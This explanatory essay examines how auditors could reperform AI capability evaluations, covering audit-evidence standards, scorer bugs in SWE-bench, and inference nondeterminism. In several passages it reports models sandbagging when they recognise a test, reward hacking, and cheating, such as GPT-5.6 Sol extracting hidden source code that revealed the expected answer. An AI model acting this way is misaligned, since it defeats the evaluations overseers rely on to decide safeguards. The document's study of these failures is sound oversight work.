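# Rerunning AI capability evaluations as audit evidence

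## What reperformance means, and what a capability evaluation leaves on record

Reperformance is an audit procedure in which the auditor independently redoes work that a company's staff did and compares the result with what the company recorded. For example, a financial auditor might redo a bank reconciliation. AI developers now keep records that outsiders have reason to check in the same way. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when its testers set it up to perform well, rather than what it tends to do in ordinary use. Developers use these tests to find out whether a model can do things such as break into computer networks or take over AI research from people. Many have policies that require them to add safeguards or restrict the model if the results put it above a capability threshold, which is a level of ability described in the policy. Often the same company designs, runs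 and grades the test.

In a hypothetical case, a developer notes in its file that a new model scored 38% on a set of 100 hacking tasks, below the capability threshold of 50%, and therefore requires no further safeguards. The score and the conclusion together are the recorded result. To decide whether to believe it, an auditor could question the engineers, read the file, check the arithmetic, or get access to the model and have it attempt the tasks again (a rerun).

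Access to a company's records does not by itself settle which side of a threshold a model falls on. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a risk report in August 2026. METR, a nonprofit that studies the abilities of AI agents and whether developers can keep control of them, examined part of it in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR had seen a private version of the report and a good deal of other non-public data. It agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

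### Audit evidence and how auditors obtain it

Auditors of companies listed in the United States follow the standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which covers evidence in *AS 1105*. Many other countries adopt International Standard on Auditing 500 (ISA 500), from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). The Irish regulator's edition is IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 500* (2023). The PCAOB and IAASB wrote these standards for financial statements, so applying their terms to an AI developer's tests is an argument by analogy. The IAASB is also revising ISA 500. Its *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) include a new definition of audit evidence, with comments due by 15 December 2026, and its *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) schedules the final version for the last quarter of 2027.

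The PCAOB currently defines audit evidence as all the information an auditor uses to reach the conclusions behind an opinion, including information that contradicts management. Under the Irish text, the absence of information can also be evidence, such as when management refuses to give a statement the auditor requested. A developer's refusal to hand over its test logs would presumably count too.

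Sufficiency measures how much evidence the auditor has. The amount required rises with the risk and falls as the quality of the evidence improves. Appropriateness measures that quality, which consists of relevance and reliability. The PCAOB warns that more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality. An auditor who repeats the 100 hacking tasks twenty times with a tool that crashes whenever the model edits a file will have a lot of evidence, but none of it will be appropriate for supporting a claim about what the model can do.

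Relevance depends partly on the direction of the possible error. In IAASA's example of accounts payable, an auditor who suspects that a company has overstated its debts can examine the debts on its books, but one who suspects understatement has to look at later payments and unpaid invoices. With a below-threshold claim, the main worry is that the recorded 38% understates what the model can do, and re-examining the recorded attempts may reveal little about that.

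The PCAOB's rules of thumb are that evidence is more reliable when it comes from a knowledgeable independent source than from inside the company, and when the auditor obtains it directly rather than through someone else. Information that the company produces is more reliable when the company's controls over it work.

Both boards describe the same seven procedures. The examples from AI testing here are illustrations, not theirs:

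- Inquiry is asking knowledgeable people, such as the engineers who ran the test.
- Observation is watching others do the work, for instance while staff launch an evaluation.
- Inspection is examining records or physical assets. Here that mostly means code, settings and logs.
- Confirmation is a direct written answer from a third party. A cloud provider might confirm how much computing time the developer used on a given day.
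- Recalculation is checking the arithmetic of a record.
- Reperformance is "the independent execution of procedures or controls that were originally performed by company personnel", in the PCAOB's definition.
- Analytical procedures test whether figures fit together plausibly. A new model that scores well below its predecessor on one test and well above it on all the others would call for an explanation.

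IAASA's definition of reperformance is nearly identical, except that the original work must have formed part of the company's internal control. Both definitions require the work to be independent, so an auditor who watches the developer's engineers run the tasks has observed the evaluation, not reperformed it. The phrase "company personnel" also matters, because developers sometimes hire outside specialists to run or grade a test. Under the PCAOB's separate rules for a company's specialists, the auditor examines the specialist's skill and ties to the company, then the data, assumptions and methods.

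### What the ranking of procedures applies to

Auditors have a reason to prefer reperformance where it is possible. The PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the standard for auditing a company's internal control over financial reporting, ranks four tests by the evidence they ordinarily produce, from least to most: inquiry, observation, inspection of documents, and reperformance. It does not explain the order, but the PCAOB's remarks on the separate procedures in *AS 1105* supply most of the reasons. Inquiry yields only what people say, and the board does not accept it as enough by itself. Observation covers only the time when the auditor is present, and people may work differently when someone is watching. Inspection can cover past work, but the reliability of a record depends on its source and on how the company produced it. With reperformance, the auditor obtains the result first-hand.

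This ranking covers tests of controls, and it doesn't apply to everything an auditor might want to know. A control is a step that a company takes to prevent or catch errors, such as having a second person review every score before publication. An auditor tests a control to find out whether it works, and uses a substantive procedure to look for an error in the reported figure itself. The difference between the two is their purpose, and one piece of work can serve both.

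A capability evaluation both produces a figure and serves as the control meant to stop a dangerous model from being released without safeguards. A rerun tests the figure most directly. If the auditor also gets about 38%, that partly supports the figure, but the company's review step may still be worthless and may have had no error to catch this time. Similarly, the PCAOB says a material weakness, its term for a serious flaw in controls, can exist even when the financial statements contain no material misstatement.

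Something close to this happened with Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which the company argued that catastrophic risk from its model Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR (2026) found that the company's summary of an internal survey on model use had counted one missing response as a negative one. METR also considered the survey weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Yet METR agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own evaluations of the model, so a reviewer who checked only whether the conclusion was right would have passed the report.

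Reperformance is also limited as a test of controls. The PCAOB distinguishes design effectiveness (whether a control would do its job if people operated it as prescribed) from operating effectiveness (whether they do operate it that way). It lists inquiry, observation and inspection as tests of both, but reperformance only as a test of operation. The order of the four tests is therefore no evidence that a rerun can validate an evaluation's design. If the hacking tasks have little to do with real attacks, a rerun won't fix that, because it uses the same tasks.

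### The parts of a capability evaluation

Auditors often look for the points where an error could enter by doing a walkthrough, which AS 2201 describes as following one transaction from its origin through the company's systems to the financial records. An auditor can follow the 38% in the same way. Suppose the model attempted each of the 100 tasks five times and succeeded in 190 of the 500 attempts. The table lists the choices behind the 38% and the records a careful developer would keep. In the table, a token is the fragment of text a model reads or writes at one step.

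| Step | What the developer chooses | Record it should leave |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Which saved copy of the model's weights to test | An identifier and date, with a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights |
| Tasks | Which tasks to include, in which version | The task files, and a list of exclusions with reasons |
| Harness | The prompts, tools, memory, retries and control logic through which the model works | The exact version of the code and its configuration |
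| Budget | The tokens, attempts, time and money allowed | The limits in the configuration, and logs of actual use |
| Sampling settings | How much chance enters the model's choice of each token, and how long it may reason | The parameters sent with each request |
| Scorer | The program, model or person that decides whether an attempt succeeded | The scorer's code or grading instructions, and a verdict for every attempt |
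| Aggregation | How 500 verdicts become one percentage | The analysis script and the table of verdicts |
| Comparison with the threshold | Which level applies, and with what safety margin | The policy in force that day, and a memo with the reasoning |
| Sign-off | Who accepts the conclusion | A name and date, the material that person saw, and any dissent |

The run leaves a transcript of each attempt, which records everything the model received, wrote and did. The transcript is probably the most useful record in the file, because the auditor can see in it whether the model failed at the task or failed because a tool broke. The auditor can also grade the old outputs again without running the model, which takes fewer resources than a rerun but supports a narrower conclusion.

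The aggregation step can decide the outcome. The developer's 38% is the share of successful attempts, 190 out of 500. If those successes fell on 61 of the 100 tasks, a developer that counted a task as solved after any one success in five would report 61%, which is above the threshold, from the same transcripts. How the developer scores crashes also affects the result. If 20 attempts ended because a server went down and the developer scored them as failures, leaving them out gives 190 out of 480, or 39.6%. That would not change the conclusion here, but it is the same sort of error as the missing survey response that METR found, and an auditor can catch it by recalculating from the table of verdicts, without running the model. Recalculation can't show which counting rule was right, so the auditor also needs the wording of the policy, and preferably proof that the developer picked the rule before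 it saw the scores.

The last two steps may leave the least on record. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, reviewed the published safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. It found that the frameworks sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority. If a policy sets no numerical threshold, an auditor can reproduce the score exactly and still have nothing definite to compare it with. There may also be no sign-off to inspect if nobody clearly had the authority to decide.

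IAASA notes that some electronic information may become irretrievable after a time, for instance when files change and no backups exist, so the auditor may have either to ask the company to retain it or to do the audit work while it is still available. An auditor of an AI developer would be wise to request retention before the evaluation starts.

### Auditors and evaluators

Three kinds of people might do this checking. An internal auditor works for the company, normally in a function separate from the team under review. An external auditor comes from outside and, under the PCAOB's rules, must be independent of the company. External auditors may use internal auditors' work, to a degree that depends on the internal auditors' competence and objectivity and on the risk associated with the control. The PCAOB expects internal auditors to be more competent and objective than other staff normally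 are. It also bars external auditors from using the work of anyone with low objectivity, however competent, which would seem to exclude a rerun by the engineers who produced the original score.

A third-party evaluator has a different job, which is to measure the model, usually with its own tests. Evaluators know far more about models than most auditors do, and people have tended to confuse the two roles. METR's early work is the standard example. In March 2023 it published on evaluations of GPT-4 and Claude that it had done with their developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, and some readers took these for audits. METR later said it had not meant to claim that they were, and called them "informal pilots of what an audit might involve". It gave three reasons. METR did all the work under a non-disclosure agreement, so it had neither a right nor a duty to tell outsiders what it found. Nobody had formally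 committed to taking the findings into account before deployment. The access was also inadequate; according to OpenAI, the evaluators could not fine-tune GPT-4 and never had the final version that the company deployed.

METR's role has grown since that statement. It now publishes assessments of developers' risks and reviews of their risk reports, as well as evaluations of individual models, most recently of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. METR accepts no payment for this work, though companies give it access and free tokens. It still describes the model evaluations as partly a way to "pilot third-party evaluator arrangements". METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that its early-2026 pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI "was not designed to provide robust accountability". Any of the four companies could have left without public notice before approving the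 release of its non-public information, and METR admitted that its need for good working relationships had affected some of its judgment calls.

In October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic gave six METR researchers roughly the same access as its own employees, excluding customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance. The company compared the arrangement to regulators stationing examiners inside large banks.

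For a separate project, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision on commercial and safety grounds but accepted, in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that it makes METR's work harder for others to check. An auditor relying on such a report would have to weigh the redactions, because the PCAOB requires auditors to consider how restrictions on a third party's evidence affect its reliability. The PCAOB is stricter when a company restricts the scope of the auditor's own work, in which case AS 2201 requires the auditor to disclaim an opinion or withdraw.

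Most of METR's evaluations are also not reperformance. An evaluator that runs its own tasks on the developer's model produces independent evidence about the model, which may well be more useful to the public than a confirmed 38%. But the evaluator has not carried out the developer's procedure, so a different score would not show that the developer recorded its own result wrongly.

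## What each kind of repetition can prove

An auditor who doubts the recorded 38% can repeat a little or nearly all of the developer's work. The five main options range from recounting the successes to building a new hacking test, and they catch different errors.

### Five ways to repeat the work

Recalculating the score from the stored grades takes the least effort. In the hypothetical case the auditor divides 190 by 500, but some scores come from a statistical model. METR's time horizon, for instance, is the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts that an AI agent will succeed half the time. METR finds it by fitting a curve to the agent's successes and failures on more than a hundred tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that in March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in regularization, a technique for keeping a fitted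 curve from following its data too closely. The mistake had affected METR's measurements, and an auditor who reran the old analysis script would have got the same wrong numbers. Recalculation is therefore stronger evidence if the auditor writes the calculation from scratch, which outsiders can do here because METR publishes its raw data.

Rescoring means grading the 500 stored transcripts again. If the auditor uses the developer's own scorer, this shows whether that scorer produces the recorded grades. Using a separately written scorer, or having a person read the transcripts, can also show whether the developer's scorer grades correctly.

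In a rerun on the developer's systems, the auditor launches the evaluation with the developer's code, and the model makes 500 new attempts. Even with full control of the run, the auditor depends on the developer for almost everything else, including the assurance that the tested model is the one named in the file.

For a rerun on the auditor's systems, the auditor copies the tasks, harness and scorer to machines that the developer does not control. The model may well stay where it is. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it reached the model through an API, an interface that lets outside programs send requests. Moving the rest of the setup can still expose faults that depend on the original machines. OpenAI notes in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that some tests in the first version of SWE-bench, a widely used set of coding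 problems, could fail for no good reason depending on the operating system or Python version.

Finally, the auditor can run a different evaluation of the same capability, with other tasks, another harness or both. This is not reperformance, but it needs the least cooperation, because anyone can test a public model. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists three evaluations from 2025 that METR did without company involvement, all of DeepSeek or Qwen models.

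### Which errors each one catches

Six kinds of error could have made the recorded 38% misleading. A false entry is a grade or total that did not come from the run. An arithmetic slip is a mistake in adding up, and a scorer bug gives attempts the wrong grades. In a lucky run, chance puts the score far from what the model usually gets. If the claim is that the model falls below a threshold, the concern is a score that came out low by chance. Elicitation is weak when the setup draws out less than the model can do. Unsuitable tasks measure something other than hacking ability.

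The table assumes that the auditor keeps the procedure the same in both reruns and compares only the scores. Tolerance is the difference in scores the auditor decided in advance to accept.

| Error | Recalculation | Rescoring | Rerun on developer's systems | Rerun on auditor's systems | Different evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False entry | Yes, if the stored grades are genuine | Yes, if the transcripts are genuine | Only if it moved the score beyond the tolerance | Only if it moved the score beyond the tolerance | A hint at most |
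| Arithmetic slip | Yes | Yes, once the auditor totals the new grades | Only if it moved the score beyond the tolerance | Only if it moved the score beyond the tolerance | A hint at most |
| Scorer bug | No | Yes, with a different scorer | No | Only if the bug depends on the developer's machines | A hint at most |
| Lucky run | No | No | Yes, with enough attempts | Yes, with enough attempts | A hint at most |
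| Weak elicitation | No | No | No | No | Yes, if the auditor's setup draws out more |
| Unsuitable tasks | No | No | No | No | Yes, if the new tasks are better |

A rerun does not replace simpler checks such as recalculation. If the true score was 41% and somebody entered 38%, a rerun score of 40% would be consistent with both figures, but recalculating the original score would expose the false entry.

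Recalculating the score and rescoring the transcripts also help to explain a difference. On its own, a rerun score of 47% instead of 38% could mean a false entry, a slip, an unlucky original run or a different checkpoint. If the auditor has already recalculated 38% from the grades, and got the same grades by rescoring genuine transcripts, the difference must come from how one of the two runs went or from what the auditor ran. It therefore seems sensible to recalculate first, then rescore, then rerun, even when the auditor is sure to do the rerun.

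Results from a different evaluation are harder to interpret. A score of 60% on the auditor's own hacking test may only mean that the test's tasks are easier. But if the model does what the threshold describes, the developer's conclusion is wrong, no matter how carefully it measured the 38%.

### Names for the same work elsewhere

Scientists distinguish repeatability, reproducibility and replicability, though fields disagree about which word means what. In one usage common in computing, a result is repeatable if the same team gets it again with the same setup, reproducible if another team gets it with the same setup, and replicable if another team gets it with its own setup. Under these definitions, a rerun on the auditor's systems tests reproducibility, and a different evaluation tests replicability. A rerun on the developer's systems falls between repeatability and reproducibility, since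 a new team uses the same machines. Some other fields use "reproducible" for getting the same numbers from the same data and code, which is closer to recalculation. The phrase "was reproduced" in an audit report could therefore mean several different things unless the auditor explains it.

The AI industry has another set of terms, in the Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). The Forum's members are AI developers, so this is the view of the companies that outsiders would be assessing. It groups three activities under "confirmation", meaning that the outsider works within the developer's own framework:

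- Replication testing runs key evaluations again, in the fullest version with identical prompts and scoring. It corresponds to the two kinds of rerun.
- Methodology review examines whether the tests measure what the developer claims, without running them. A reviewer might ask whether a hacking exercise tests real offensive skill or just puzzle-solving.
- Holistic review follows the reasoning from the results to the safety conclusion, looking for faults such as treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence.

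Robustness assessment is a separate category in which outsiders use their own methods. It covers running a different evaluation and trying to break a model's safeguards. The Forum has no separate category for recalculation or rescoring, which is unfortunate because they can catch a lot for the effort they take.

The Forum values replication because outsiders who follow the documented procedure may discover implementation errors, scoring biases or a surprising sensitivity to small changes in a prompt. Methodology review can't catch errors that appear only when the test runs. But the Forum also has reservations. A full replication takes a lot of time and computing power. It may need a near-identical version of the model and complete documentation, from exact prompts to grading rules, which the Forum says is often difficult to achieve. Some techniques may reveal sensitive information or company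 secrets, and a developer may have no secure way to share some of its infrastructure. A model's outputs also vary from run to run. The Forum's members have an interest in limiting what they must hand over, but these difficulties are mostly practical, and an auditor would face them anyway.

The Forum suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far below a threshold, while robustness assessment might also be useful for a model close to one. This fits the table, because near a threshold weak elicitation or unsuitable tasks could change the decision, and an unchanged rerun cannot detect either problem.

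### What follows when the scores agree

Suppose the auditor reruns the hacking evaluation and gets 39%, within the tolerance. The auditor's argument would then be:

1. The rerun used the same model and the same procedure as the original run.
2. The two results agree within the tolerance.

Therefore, the recorded result is accurate.

The rerun supplies only the second premise. For the first, the auditor needs other evidence, such as a fingerprint of the model's weights and the exact version of the harness. If the first premise is false, the agreement may be a coincidence, because a weaker checkpoint with a larger budget could also score 39%. If the scores had differed, an auditor unsure of the first premise could not tell whether the developer's record was wrong or the rerun had tested something else.

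Even if both premises hold, the argument supports only the recorded score, not the developer's conclusion about the model. It also does not prove that the developer ran the test, because someone could have correctly guessed 38% from the previous model's performance. Only the records of the original run would reveal this.

To get from the score to "the model lacks the capability", the auditor needs a third premise:

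3. If the model had the capability, the evaluation would have revealed it, with a score at or above the threshold.

With this third premise added, the argument is that a capable model would have scored at least 50% and this model scored about 38%, so it is not capable in the sense that the policy describes. The conclusion depends mostly on the third premise, and OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) lists several ways in which that premise can fail. The model may refuse the tasks, some tasks may be impossible to complete, or the model may recognise the test and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI also counts avoidable weak elicitation as a failure of measurement. All of these problems can recur in a rerun, so no number of matching reruns supports the premise.

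Evidence for the third premise has to come from tests designed for the purpose. OpenAI describes one by Apollo Research, an organisation that looks for deceptive behaviour in models. Apollo gave GPT-5.5 a context in which high scores might lead the developer to remove its knowledge or block its release. The model still answered correctly, which is some evidence against sandbagging. However, in 52% of the samples, Apollo found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected its alignment was being tested, compared with none in the comparison samples. A model that suspects such a test may behave differently outside one, so the result is only limited reassurance.

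A developer that reports a score above the threshold needs a different third premise: that the model could not have got the score without the capability. Reward hacking, in which a model gets credit through a shortcut in the task or scorer, would undermine this premise, as would contamination, in which the model has already seen the answers or can look them up. Wrongly placing a model above the threshold may lead the developer to add unnecessary safeguards, but it is less dangerous than wrongly placing one below.

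### A scorer bug that reproduces perfectly

The two-premise argument can fail even for the score. Suppose each hacking task contains a hidden string and the model succeeds by submitting it, but the scorer rejects any correct string followed by a full stop. In the original run, the scorer wrongly rejects 80 of 500 attempts. The file therefore records a score of 38%, although the model really succeeded in 270 attempts, or 54%, which is above the threshold.

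The auditor reruns everything with the same model, tasks and scorer. The scorer again reports a success rate of about 38%, although the model again succeeds in about 54% of its attempts. Twenty more reruns would only make the auditor more confident in the wrong number, because averaging over many runs reduces chance errors but not the scorer's consistent undercount.

The argument holds if "accurate" means only that the developer's procedure gives about 38%, but people who read the audit opinion will probably take 38% as a statement about the model. On the narrow reading, the third premise fails because of the bug, since the model had the ability and the evaluation did not reveal it. Someone reading a sample of the failed transcripts might well have caught the bug without any new runs.

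SWE-bench Verified shows that the problem is realistic. It consists of 500 coding tasks from open-source projects, and OpenAI used it partly to track capabilities under its safety policy. For each task, the model gets a description of a fault in a program and writes a fix, and hidden tests decide whether the fix works. OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently over 64 independent runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each one, and another team checked any issue they raised. OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of these tasks had material flaws in the tests, the description or both.

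In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required details that a correct fix did not need. One test imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that appeared nowhere in the description, so a correct fix that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description hadn't asked for. One problem described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests covered three. Another 5.1% had other flaws.

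The 64 runs helped OpenAI find suspicious problems, but people had to read the problems and the tests to tell which were broken and which were just hard. Even careful reading can miss flaws. OpenAI had built SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to weed them out, and had three experts review each of 1,699 candidates. The later reviewers had the advantage of knowing which problems a strong model kept failing.

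The 59.4% figure applies only to problems that o3 had trouble with. It amounts to 82 broken problems, or about 16% of the full benchmark. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score about 84%, and the best reported score had already reached 80.9%. An auditor who reran that top-scoring model and got about 81% again would have confirmed the score, but could easily blame the model for failures caused by the broken problems.

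There were errors in the other direction too. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task description did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. A rerun of the same model would presumably benefit from the same memory.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later had to retract the recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the company estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. Some have tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. The best models had by then passed 80.3% of the 731 public tasks. If 30% are broken, a model that passed every sound task would reach only about 70%, so roughly ten percentage points of that score must have come from broken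 tasks. (Some of those passes may have been deserved, since a test that checks too little also accepts a complete fix.)

Two reviews of the same flagged tasks gave OpenAI different counts of broken tasks. Software agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, identified 200, and a separate group of engineers identified 249. An auditor who rescores by hand should expect some similar disagreement, and it would help to have more than one person grade the doubtful cases.

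### How a scoring decision moves a result without a new run

People can disagree about what should count as success even when the scorer works as intended. For example, to measure time horizons, METR runs each task six times, then uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag runs that may involve reward hacking. Several people review the flagged runs and change the grades where necessary.

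According to OpenAI, GPT-5.4's successes initially implied a time horizon of about 13 hours. Human reviewers found that some of these successes had come from reward hacking, and excluding them lowered the estimate to about 6 hours without any new runs.

A few grades can matter this much because long tasks are scarce. When METR (2026) revised its task collection in January, it raised the number of tasks that should take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It changed or removed other tasks, generally because the description was confusing, the task was easy to cheat on or the scoring had errors. In the same update, METR also switched to new evaluation software and re-estimated 14 models. The estimates changed somewhat, but an auditor could not tell from the old and new figures alone whether the tasks or the software were responsible.

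METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR's standard rule is to mark such attempts as failures, which gave an estimate of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Leaving the attempts out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, because several of the most informative long tasks then had no data. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR did not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

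A rerun under the same rule might well land near 11 hours again, but that would not show that the rule was right. Cheating on a task doesn't show whether a model could have done it honestly, so the standard rule may understate the model's ability. Choosing a rule would be even harder for a hacking evaluation, because breaking into the test environment arguably demonstrates the skill being tested. METR also believes that the harness's prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. An auditor who changed a few sentences of the instructions might therefore get a different score for an equally capable model.

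METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It judged the model's abilities from the long-term trend in AI capabilities and from other benchmark scores. Those scores came from OpenAI, so an auditor would also have to check them before counting them as independent confirmation.

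## Why the same model gives different outputs on a second run

Even if the auditor uses the same checkpoint, tasks, harness and scoring rule as the developer, the 500 new attempts will almost certainly differ from the originals. Some of the variation comes from randomness the developer left in on purpose, some from rounding in the computer's arithmetic, and some from the machines and networks the model uses during a task. If engineers accept slower runs, they can now remove the first two sources, so under the right conditions an auditor can reproduce a transcript word for word.

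### Sampling

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step, it calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. The software around the model then picks a token. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is. At a high temperature the probabilities become more equal, and at temperature zero the software always picks the most probable token.

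Developers have good reasons to test at a temperature above zero. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) notes that sampling several lines of reasoning and taking a vote on the answer solves more maths problems than a single attempt. But a model that starts a hacking task by scanning the network in six attempts out of ten may well start differently when the auditor reruns the task.

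Software normally derives its random choices from a starting number called the seed. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) explains that when a server handles several requests together, the usual sampling function does not guarantee the same choices from the same seed. SGLang, an open-source program for running models, has a replacement that always makes the same choice from the same input and seed. A seed in the developer's log is therefore of little use unless the auditor also knows which serving software produced the run.

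### Rounding and other people's requests

Temperature zero ought to give identical outputs, but rounding gets in the way. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so a total can depend on the order of addition. Take a computer that keeps three significant digits and has to add 1230, 4 and 4:

- (1230 + 4) + 4: the first sum is 1234, which the computer rounds to 1230. The second 4 disappears in the same way, and the answer is 1230.
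- 1230 + (4 + 4): the bracket gives 8, and the computer rounds 1238 to 1240.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports a test in which a program added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

A model computes an enormous number of such sums for every token. The graphics processors (GPUs) that run it split each sum into parts, add up the parts in parallel and combine the results. Thinking Machines Lab disputes the common explanation that a language model's outputs vary because these parts finish in an unpredictable order. It notes that a GPU can multiply the same two matrices repeatedly and get the same answer to the last bit, and that models rarely need any operation whose order depends on which part finishes first.

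It attributes the differences to batching, in which a server saves time by processing several users' requests together. The GPU programs that do the arithmetic, called kernels, split their sums differently for large and small batches because the fastest method depends on the size. When other customers send more requests, the auditor's request lands in a larger batch, and the kernels add its numbers in a different order. Other customers' traffic can therefore change the answer, although none of their text enters it. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives the same explanation.

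An auditor with a private server would avoid other users' traffic, but batch sizes could still vary between runs. The 100 hacking tasks take different lengths of time, so the batch shrinks and grows as attempts finish, and this pattern may differ on a second run.

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different responses, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 runs were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed in describing where Feynman was born, with "Queens, New York" in 992 runs and "New York City" in the other 8. Both are true, so a scorer checking his birthplace should have accepted every response despite the differences in text.

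### Precision and hardware

The size of the rounding error also depends on the number format. Developers commonly run models in BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps between two and three significant decimal digits, close to the three-digit computer described above. FP32, a 32-bit format, keeps about seven.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, tested whether hardware and batch size change benchmark scores. They ran four small models at temperature zero on five sets of maths and coding problems. Each model worked through each set in 12 configurations, which covered every combination of two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes. They compared number formats separately and kept everything else the same.

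The largest spread came from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Its accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 configurations in BF16, and zero in FP32. The abstract describes this as "up to 9% variation", but a standard deviation is a typical distance from the average, so the gap between the best and worst configurations must have been wider. But the competition has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was about one point. That is probably a better guide to an evaluation with 500 attempts, though the exact figure can't be assumed to hold for a different model doing different tasks.

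Answer lengths varied more. For an average AIME question, the standard deviation of this model's output length across the configurations was about 9,200 tokens, with a limit of 32,768. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model of similar size that does not reason at length, it was 211 tokens. This variation could affect a capability evaluation, since an attempt that finishes within the token limit on one set of machines might run out of tokens on another.

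FP32 reduces the differences between runs, but Yuan and colleagues say that it doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. Their own method, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits but calculates in 32, which uses 34% less memory than full FP32 and is nearly as stable. With both methods, a few percent of the MATH500 answers still differed somewhere between configurations.

The problem still matters at higher temperatures. When Yuan and colleagues switched to random sampling and averaged 16 runs of the AIME problems, the same model's score in BF16 still had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across configurations. They attribute this largely to rounding, but random sampling alone could produce a similar spread, and with 64 runs FP32 varied more than BF16.

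### From one token to a different attempt

Most rounding errors are too small to change the output, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one configuration gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, so the model wrote "have" instead.

The model reads each word it generates as part of its input for the next one, so a different word affects every later choice. Gond and colleagues compared outputs from a small Llama model running one request at a time with outputs to the same prompts under normal traffic. The two versions typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, almost none of their tokens matched position by position. This comparison only measures wording, so some of the later text may have had much the same meaning.

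In a hacking task, the changed word could be the start of a command. Suppose the model is almost equally likely to look for a stored password or test a web form, and a rounding difference leads it to test the form. It reads the error messages, forms a theory about the site's software and spends its remaining 200 steps pursuing it. In the original run, it found the password in ten steps. Longer attempts have more of these near-ties, and more steps in which the effects of an early change can grow.

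In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how much token probabilities changed between runs. They ran ten questions from a general knowledge test 50 times each per setting, alongside other randomly chosen questions, on four models and four types of processor. They compared runs only up to the first point where the texts differed, so that the preceding text was always the same. About 90% of the probabilities they tracked changed by less than 0.01%, and about 1% changed by as much as 5%. The larger changes were concentrated among tokens with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9.

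The formula that turns scores into probabilities explains this pattern. When one token's score is far above the rest, a small error leaves its probability close to one, but when two scores are close together, the same error shifts the probabilities noticeably. Fu and colleagues found similar variation on all four processors and in versions of one model from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. They suggest that testers might estimate how sensitive a result is from the probabilities in a single run. This would help auditors if it worked, but they did not test it on benchmark scores, and frontier models are much larger and run on many GPUs at once.

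Fu and colleagues found more variation in larger batches, while Yuan and colleagues found slightly less. Part of the reason may be that Fu's group changed the other questions in the batch on a single processor, whereas Yuan's group changed the type and number of GPUs. An auditor therefore can't assume that either a large or a small batch is safer, and should use the original batch size if the developer recorded it.

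### The environment in agent tasks

All of these experiments used questions that a model answers in one go. In an agent task the model also runs commands and reads the results, which gives variation more ways in:

- A download fails or a connection times out during one attempt and not another.
- A target program takes three seconds longer to start, and the model concludes that it is broken.
- The harness allows an hour per attempt, and a busy server lets the model take fewer steps in that hour.
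- The hacking tools have had an update since the original run, and one of them now prints a different warning.

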